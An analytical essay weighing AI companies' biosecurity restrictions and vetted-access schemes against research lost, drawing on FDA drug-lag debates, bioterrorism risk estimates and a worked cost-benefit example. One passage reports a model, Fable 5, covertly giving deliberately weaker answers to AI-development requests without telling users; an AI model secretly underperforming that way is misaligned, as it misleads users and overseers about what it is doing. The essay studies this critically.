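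An AI company can vet a user's purpose, which no drug regulator can quite do. When the FDA lets some seriously ill patients take experimental drugs, it vets the drug and the patient's condition.

### Who is left out

Vetting favours organisations that already have a compliance department. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms of another of the company's schemes, for researchers who need its ordinary models with fewer biology blocks. Applicants must belong to an organisation that OpenAI can verify. OpenAI asks the organisation to have channels for reporting misconduct, review regularly who has access, run background checks where appropriate, and name a person to watch for insider threats. The organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. If somebody breaks the terms and a third party is harmed, the organisation must cover OpenAI's resulting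 costs, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this.

Each of these conditions is reasonable for a model that might help someone make a pathogen. Together, though, they require about the same amount of work from a group of any size, so they burden small groups most. If compliance takes 200 hours a year, that is 12 minutes per scientist at a company with 1,000 scientists and a full working week per scientist in a laboratory of five. The promise to cover OpenAI's costs is also a greater financial risk for a laboratory with one grant than for Moderna.

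Independent researchers, retired scientists, people between jobs and founders who have not yet registered a company cannot join, because they have no organisation to vouch for them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help-centre notice about access for selected institutions, that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects.

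Poorer countries may lose most, only partly because of price. A laboratory in West Africa might study Lassa fever, a viral disease that is common there and that few drug companies work on. Anthropic's classifier still restricts virology, among other fields, while climate scientists and astronomers anywhere can use Fable freely. Infectious diseases cause a larger share of deaths in poor countries than in rich ones, so a filter aimed at viruses restricts more of the research that poor countries need. Their laboratories are also less likely to have the security staff that would get them past the filter.

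Free access doesn't solve this. In August, Anthropic announced 10,000 free or cheap subscriptions for scientists around the world, open to laboratories at universities and non-profit institutions. Any researcher can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits for a research project. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) names 20 partners in an expansion of the credits scheme. But when Anthropic announced the subscriptions, it said that biologists and chemists would still have to use Opus models. A Lassa researcher could therefore get a free subscription and still be unable to use the stronger model, even by paying for it.

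Companies still have reason to keep the conditions for small laboratories. Access is easier to steal from a group with nobody watching its accounts, and an attacker posing as a scientist could invent a five-person company more easily than a university. It would be better for a university or a national health institute to apply once and supervise access for many small groups, which would spread the fixed cost, although researchers whom no institution will sponsor would still be left out.

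### Customers, governments and blame

Critics of the FDA say it errs towards delay because Congress and the press punish it for approving bad drugs but hardly notice late ones. A user who wants Fable 5 and gets Opus instead notices at once, because the screen shows a message, and can complain publicly or pay a competitor.

Fable 5 had another restriction, on requests about building advanced AI models, which Anthropic estimated would affect only about 0.03% of traffic. The model gave deliberately weaker answers to these requests without telling the user, rather than refusing or switching to another model. On launch day, researchers found the restriction described in the model's 319-page safety document and were furious. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company apologised within about a day and promised to make the restriction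 visible.

The episode is weaker evidence about biology than it looks. Critics objected mainly to the secrecy, and Anthropic gave way on that but kept the restriction. Anthropic disclosed the biology filter from the start, and it affected many more people, yet the company took 58 days to change it. Part of the delay was technical, since retraining a classifier takes longer than adding a notice. But Anthropic kept the old filter on in the meantime despite customers' anger.

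Commercial pressure seems to have affected the release date more than it affected the biology filter. If Fable 5 handled 95% of cases normally, most customers had little to complain about, while holding back the whole model would have annoyed all of them. A company in that position can release a model too early and still block too much in one field, and the two errors affect different people. An FDA official deciding on a single drug has less room to err in both directions at once.

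The size of the possible harm can also make a company either more or less cautious. A pandemic that began with a chatbot's help would probably destroy the company that made the chatbot, which gives the company a strong reason for caution. But the pandemic could also do far more damage than any company could pay for, mostly to people who were never customers. Because owners can lose only what they have invested, they may take risks that the public would not accept. Releasing a model brings rewards every month, while a disaster may never happen, so a company without a recent scare may drift towards release. One that has just had a scare, or an order from the government, may block more than the evidence justifies. Fable 5's return from its suspension with tighter limits on programming fits the second pattern.

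Carpenter found that the FDA moved faster on diseases whose patients were well organised. AI companies probably also respond faster to customers who can reach them easily. A large drug company can telephone its account manager about a blocked request, but the Lassa laboratory has only a feedback button.

Anthropic has another conflict of interest, which the FDA avoids because it does not make drugs. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI* reports that the company has built its own biology laboratory and announced in June that it would begin early-stage work on treatments for diseases that other companies find unprofitable. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Still, a company that does biology while deciding which other biologists may use its best model could unintentionally favour itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads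 the research group Fast AI, raised this objection to the limits on AI research, where he said Anthropic let itself use its top model for work it hindered in others. The danger is smaller in biology as long as Anthropic keeps to neglected diseases and admits its competitors to the access programme, and an outside body that reviewed rejected applications would reduce it further.

The fifth assumption therefore doesn't hold in general. Critics of the FDA can presume that the agency is too cautious, even if they sometimes overstate this. Judging whether an AI company is too cautious requires looking at which requests it blocks, who sends them and what has happened to the company recently.

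### Cures that nobody misses

Users can tell when a request is blocked, but nobody can observe a discovery that the block prevented. A virologist who gets an answer from Opus can't compare it with the one Fable would have given. If Opus suggests two ways to stabilise a vaccine and Fable would have suggested a third that worked, neither she nor the patients who might have benefited will know to complain. A scientist who has heard that Fable blocks virology may not ask at all, in which case even Anthropic has no record of her project.

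This part of the drug lag argument applies almost unchanged to AI restrictions, and it is the most important part. Complaints measure annoyance. They come from pupils with biology homework as much as from people close to a cure, so a company that responds to the number of complaints will unblock the homework first. Anthropic did roughly this in August, when it unblocked everyday questions, which caused most of the fallbacks, and left professional research blocked. That order makes sense for safety, because the everyday questions were the least dangerous. But the 85% fall in fallbacks may have recovered much less than 85% of the lost medical benefit.

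How much a biosecurity restriction blocks depends on the user. Moderna and universities with good compliance offices lose weeks and then get the full model. An independent virologist can lose far more, especially when the fallback model refuses her too. Estimates of the harm should count these groups separately, because an average over all scientists would hide the few who lose nearly everything.

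Researchers could use the staggered release of GPT-Rosalind to measure some of this. For nearly five months, qualified American organisations could use the model and similar ones abroad could not. Researchers could compare how many experiments, preprints and patent applications each group produced before, during and after that period. The result would be rough, because American laboratories differ from foreign ones in other ways and five months is far too short for a new medicine to appear. OpenAI and Anthropic could improve it by publishing how many organisations from each country apply, how many are rejected, and how long decisions take. AI companies could also set deadlines for these decisions, as the FDA has had for its own since 1992.

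## Weighing forgone benefits against averted risk

Nobody can set weeks of lost research against a lower chance of an attack until both are in the same unit. The welfare argument counts deaths. On that measure, and leaving natural pandemics aside for now, a restriction passes the earlier test if

cut in the yearly chance of an attack × expected deaths per attack > yearly deaths from lost research

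For instance, if a restriction lowers the yearly chance of an attack from 1.0% to 0.9%, and an attack would kill 2 million people on average, the restriction prevents an average of 2,000 deaths a year. It is worth having if the lost research would have saved fewer than 2,000 lives a year.

Counting only deaths leaves out the pain that medicines relieve, as well as the schools that epidemics close and the businesses they bankrupt. It also gives a child and a 90-year-old the same weight, which Philipson and Sun avoided by counting years of life. Economists have ways of handling these problems, but it is much harder to find a credible estimate of the chance of an attack.

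### Estimating the chance of an attack

With no past attacks to count, researchers can break an attack into steps and estimate each one. Righetti (2025) did this in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. He considered only attacks in which "lone wolves" make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. "Lone wolves" here means up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation.

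Righetti started with the number of people who have the relevant education and can afford the equipment, which costs roughly $10,000 to $100,000. He multiplied that number by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles such as DNA screening and the police, and the share who would try in a given year. The table shows his central estimates, with arrows where help from a future AI system would change them.

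| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | People with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

He then gave each release a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, which would kill about 2.5 million people on average.

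The AI system in this scenario passes two tests. It enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus from start to finish within three months, and it helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. Righetti estimated that without new safeguards, the chance of a lone-wolf epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0% a year. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase of 12,000. If AI also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus, the total would be about 50,000.

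Nearly half of the rise in probability comes from Righetti's assumption that people without PhDs would be twice as likely to try if they expected AI to help them succeed. Without that doubling, multiplying his central estimates gives about 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%. The assumption is plausible, but laboratory trials can't test it.

The figure of 12,000 is also the difference between two middle estimates, but an expected value should be an average. Righetti's 90% range for deaths with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. If the uncertainty is roughly log-normal, as he often assumed for his inputs, the average is roughly 60,000 deaths a year with AI help and 8,000 without it. The increase would then be around 50,000 instead of 12,000, but most of it would come from the highest guesses, which are the hardest to check.

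Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their combined median rose from 0.1% to 0.6% for the annual probability, and from 2,000 to 8,000 for deaths. The experts' estimates alone rose from 5,000 deaths to 7,000. These figures are close to Righetti's given how uncertain everyone was, but the reviewers had read his draft first, so their estimates were not an independent check. GovAI's web page for the report gives about 10,000 deaths a year and a rise in probability from 0.1% to 0.6%, which matches the reviewers' probabilities rather than his.

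All of this covers one kind of attacker. Righetti left out governments, larger groups and anthrax, so the total risk from AI misuse in biology could be higher.

### Asking forecasters

A larger survey asked forecasters directly about the total risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

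OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, although most participants thought AI would not do this until after 2030. Taken literally, then, the experts' answers imply that the risk is already 1.5%.

There is good reason not to take the earlier forecasts literally. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. They answered after o3 had passed the test, yet their median estimate for a similar event was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents, which may explain some of the gap. But people may also react more strongly to an alarming test result when it is hypothetical than when it has happened and life has gone on as before.

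The respondents also predicted the results of Hong's laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists, who presumably knew the work best, were furthest off, with a median of 40%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

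Estimates varied widely around these medians. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

The trial may also be less reassuring than it first seemed. According to Homeland Security News Wire, researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. If novices failed partly because of bad advice, and not only because laboratory work takes practice, more accurate models could help them more.

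### How much safeguards remove

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts about a scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% without new safeguards and 0.4% with them. The estimate without this AI help was 0.3%, so the safeguards would remove almost 90% of the increase.

A single company should not claim that figure for its own classifier, because the experts were judging two measures together. One would require leading models to have closed weights and protection against tricks that get past safeguards. The other would require DNA suppliers in the major economies to screen customers and orders. Both would apply across an industry, so an attacker could not simply switch to another supplier or chatbot.

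DNA order screening and AI restrictions also overlap in the attacks they prevent. If each alone would stop 70% of the added attacks, and they work independently, together they would stop 91%. The second measure adopted would therefore add only 21 percentage points. An AI restriction prevents fewer additional attacks when DNA screening is more effective.

That matters because screening delays little research. Hindustan Times reports that AI company leaders and scientists, in an open letter to the American government, called it "one of the best understood and least disruptive biosecurity measures". The AI companies had an interest in saying so, since most of the burden would fall on DNA suppliers, but they are probably right. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire. How much these rules reduce the value of AI restrictions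 depends on how many suppliers they cover.

Righetti concluded that the risk in his scenarios "demands action, but not overreaction". He favoured targeted safeguards and compared them to fitting cars with seat belts instead of banning cars. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that developers have already added safeguards to their most capable models despite incomplete evidence about the real risk.

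### A worked example

Suppose a company's model has passed Righetti's tests and adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. A restriction halves this added risk, but only for four months, because by then a rival has released an equally capable model without one. The number of deaths it averts is

12,000 × 0.5 × 4/12 = 2,000

The restriction also delays five drug programmes by three months. Each has a 10% chance of producing a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year. The number of deaths from the delay is

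5 × 0.1 × 10,000 × 3/12 = 1,250

If vetted access spares researchers 80% of the delay, that cost falls to 250.

Only the 12,000 comes from a published estimate. The other inputs are illustrative, so the table varies one input at a time to test how far each could move before the restriction led to more deaths than it prevented.

| Input | Value in the example | Restriction costs more lives without vetted access if the value is | With vetted access, if it is |
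|---|---|---|---|
| Added deaths a year from attacks | 12,000 | below 7,500 | below 1,500 |
| Share of that risk removed | 50% | below 31% | below 6% |
| Time until rivals catch up | 4 months | below 2.5 months | below 2 weeks |
| Drug programmes delayed | 5 | above 8 | above 40 |
| Chance that each produces the drug | 10% | above 16% | above 80% |
| Lives that each drug saves a year | 10,000 | above 16,000 | above 80,000 |
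| Length of the delay | 3 months | above 4.8 months | above 2 years |

Without vetted access, a modest change in any one input would reverse the answer, as would smaller changes in two inputs together. For example, if the restriction removed 40% of the risk for three months, it would avert 1,200 deaths but cause 1,250 through forgone benefits.

Published disagreements about the risk are larger than that. Righetti's reviewers implied about 6,000 added deaths a year, of which the restriction would avert 1,000. That is fewer than the deaths it would cause without vetted access, but far more than it would cause with it. The experts among the reviewers implied only about 2,000 added deaths, of which the restriction would avert roughly 330, barely more than the 250 it would cause even with vetted access. At the rough average of 50,000, it would avert more than 8,000, which exceeds the deaths it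 would cause with or without vetted access. If a model gives attackers no useful help, the restriction prevents nothing and any delay only does harm.

Vetting also carries a risk, because an attacker might pass it. In the example, vetted access saves 1,000 lives by reducing delay. It would do more harm than good only if it undid more than half of the restriction's protection, cutting the share of risk removed from 50% to below 25%. A vetting scheme would have to be very bad to do that, unless most of the risk came from people who could pass it. Biologists with PhDs are the most likely to pass, and they account for about a fifth of the risk in Righetti's scenario with AI help.

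### From a late discovery to a late treatment

The example assumes that a discovery made three months late reaches patients three months late. This probably overstates the loss.

Most drug candidates fail even after reaching human trials, so a 10% chance of success may be too generous. Many projects that a biology classifier interrupts are years away from having a drug to test. If each had a 1% chance of leading to a drug, the delay would lead to 125 deaths instead of 1,250, even without vetted access. The figure of 10,000 lives saved a year is probably generous too, since few drugs save that many.

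Trials may also remain the slowest part of the process. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi respond to Anthropic's claim that its model could make drug design ten times as fast. They argue that AI makes it easier to find a promising molecule but does little to shorten the work of proving that the molecule helps patients. If finding a molecule takes four years and testing and approval take eight, making the first stage ten times as fast cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4, a large improvement but far less than tenfold.

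A few months' delay in discovering a drug can matter even though its trials take years. If the trials take eight years whenever they begin, starting three months late means finishing three months late. The delay can matter less when more drugs are ready for trials than can be tested. Suppose there are enough patients and money for ten trials a year, and companies already have fifteen candidates ready. If a restriction holds up one of the fifteen, another takes its place, and patients lose only the difference in value between the two drugs.

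It is uncertain whether such a queue will form. Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA* quotes a forecast by the policy writer Dean Ball that, late in this decade, AI will produce new drugs so quickly that the FDA's backlog will reach record highs, and agrees that AI will strain the system. Because the FDA works to deadlines, the queue might instead form earlier, among companies looking for trial patients and investors. Either way, the more AI speeds up discovery, the less is lost by delaying any one discovery.

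Off-label prescribing lets some discoveries skip much of the wait. If AI finds a new use for an approved drug, a delay in finding it could delay treatment by the same amount. Marginal Revolution gives the example of dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors began giving to COVID-19 patients within hours of a favourable trial result. The blog claims that a million people would probably have died if the drug had needed new FDA trials, but it gives no calculation. Doctors also relied on evidence from a large randomised trial, so the new use still needed testing, though not separate approval.

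### Lost drugs and compounding delays

The example counts each delay once, but a restriction does more damage if it stops a programme completely. Suppose one of the five programmes loses its funding during the three months and closes. It had a 10% chance of saving 10,000 lives a year, so the expected loss is 1,000 lives each year until another team finds the drug. After two years, that loss alone equals the 2,000 deaths the restriction averted.

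Discoveries also help researchers make other discoveries. Suppose that each year's medical research adds 100,000 to the number of lives medicine saves annually. If a restriction delayed all of this research by three months, medicine would save 25,000 fewer lives in every later year for as long as progress continued at that rate. If it delayed only 1% of the research, the loss would be 250 lives a year, or more than 2,000 in total after eight years. On this view, the worked example greatly understates the benefits lost to restrictions.

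The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Don't fear biotech progress. Fear medical stagnation* makes this kind of case with mRNA vaccines. Researchers first used fatty particles to carry mRNA into cells in 1989 and tested the approach in mice in the early 1990s. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome, but no factories were ready to make billions of doses. The essay argues that if mRNA medicines had gone on sale decades earlier, the factories would have existed and vaccination might have begun in time to suppress the virus.

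The essay blames the late arrival of mRNA medicines on a long decline in the number of new drugs per dollar of research, and especially on an increasingly cautious FDA. It probably exaggerates how soon they could have been ready. Early versions provoked inflammation, and Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman did not publish their solution until 2005. The example is also mainly about what happens after a discovery, so it is a better argument for faster trials and more factories than for letting anyone ask an AI model about virology.

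Cheaper drug discovery might also ease the bottleneck in clinical trials. If AI helps companies choose better molecules, fewer will fail in trials. Marginal Revolution suggests that a large increase in drug candidates could make other countries' regulators, especially China's, more competitive with the FDA, which would pressure the agency to change.

The benefit a restriction forgoes depends on how long it lasts and what it covers. After a four-month restriction ends, researchers can run the blocked analyses, and much of the field may catch up within a year. A permanent block on a widely used method could hold back all the work that would have built on it. Knowledge useful for attacks also accumulates, so compounding is not only a reason for fewer restrictions. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's own essay, laboratory progress has made bioterrorism conceivable on a much greater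 scale.

### Research that protects against pandemics

Some blocked research would have made pandemics less deadly, and that loss counts against the protection a restriction gives.

Marani and colleagues estimate a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic as severe as COVID-19. If each such pandemic kills 15 million people, natural pandemics cause roughly 300,000 expected deaths a year, 25 times the added deaths in Righetti's main scenario. Suppose an AI-assisted vaccine or detection method would reduce that toll by 2%, or 6,000 deaths a year. Delaying it by four months would lead to 2,000 more deaths, enough to cancel the restriction's entire benefit in the worked example.

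Exempting defenders, such as researchers working on pandemic vaccines, may therefore matter more than exempting everyone else. A scheme that spared 80% of researchers from delay, but not these defenders, could still do more harm than good.

Defensive work is hard to separate from dangerous work because both can require the same analysis. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends assessing safer alternatives before such research begins. For defenders, that could mean checking whether a less capable model is good enough. Many useful defences, such as better ventilation and larger stocks of masks, don't require a restricted model.

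Governments and companies have started to treat defence as a separate use of AI. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* calls for American investment in AI for disease surveillance, vaccines, treatments and "attribution", or working out who made a pathogen. Reliable attribution might deter governments from using one, though it would do less to deter an attacker who expected to die. According to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*, DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs say they have built more than 15 partnerships to prevent misuse and help others prepare for outbreaks.

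### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026, Britain announced the most ambitious attempt so far. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports that the government will spend £165 million on biosecurity and AI, with £100 million going to a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million to surveillance and to vaccines and treatments for the most worrying pathogens.

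Hindustan Times describes the lab's aims as speeding up medical research and ensuring that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The government's announcement, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, puts more emphasis on defence. The lab will be an independent non-profit and will begin by developing ways to detect outbreaks earlier and produce vaccines and treatments faster. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that testing AI models for dangerous abilities remains mainly the job of the AI Security Institute, which received another £120 million in the same package.

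Britain is pursuing both aims by treating users differently. AI companies keep their restrictions on the public but give the lab trusted access to some of their most capable models. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits and technical support. Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and explore giving it access too.

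The credits are worth less than the same amount in cash, because the lab can spend them only on the donors' models. They also give the lab a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose restrictions it might need to criticise. If the lab's scientists find that a classifier is blocking important vaccine research elsewhere, they should be able to say so publicly without risking their own access.

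The public money looks worth spending even if the lab achieves very little. Reid puts the £100 million at about $134 million. Righetti valued each death averted at $8.75 million, a figure he took from an American government agency. At that value, the lab pays for itself if it prevents 16 deaths.

It is less clear how much the lab will reduce the research lost to restrictions. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that details of the lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge. The most important detail is whether outside laboratories can use the restricted models through it. If only the lab's own scientists can, Britain will have paid for an exemption for one well-connected institution, and most people working on pandemic defence will face the same filters as before.
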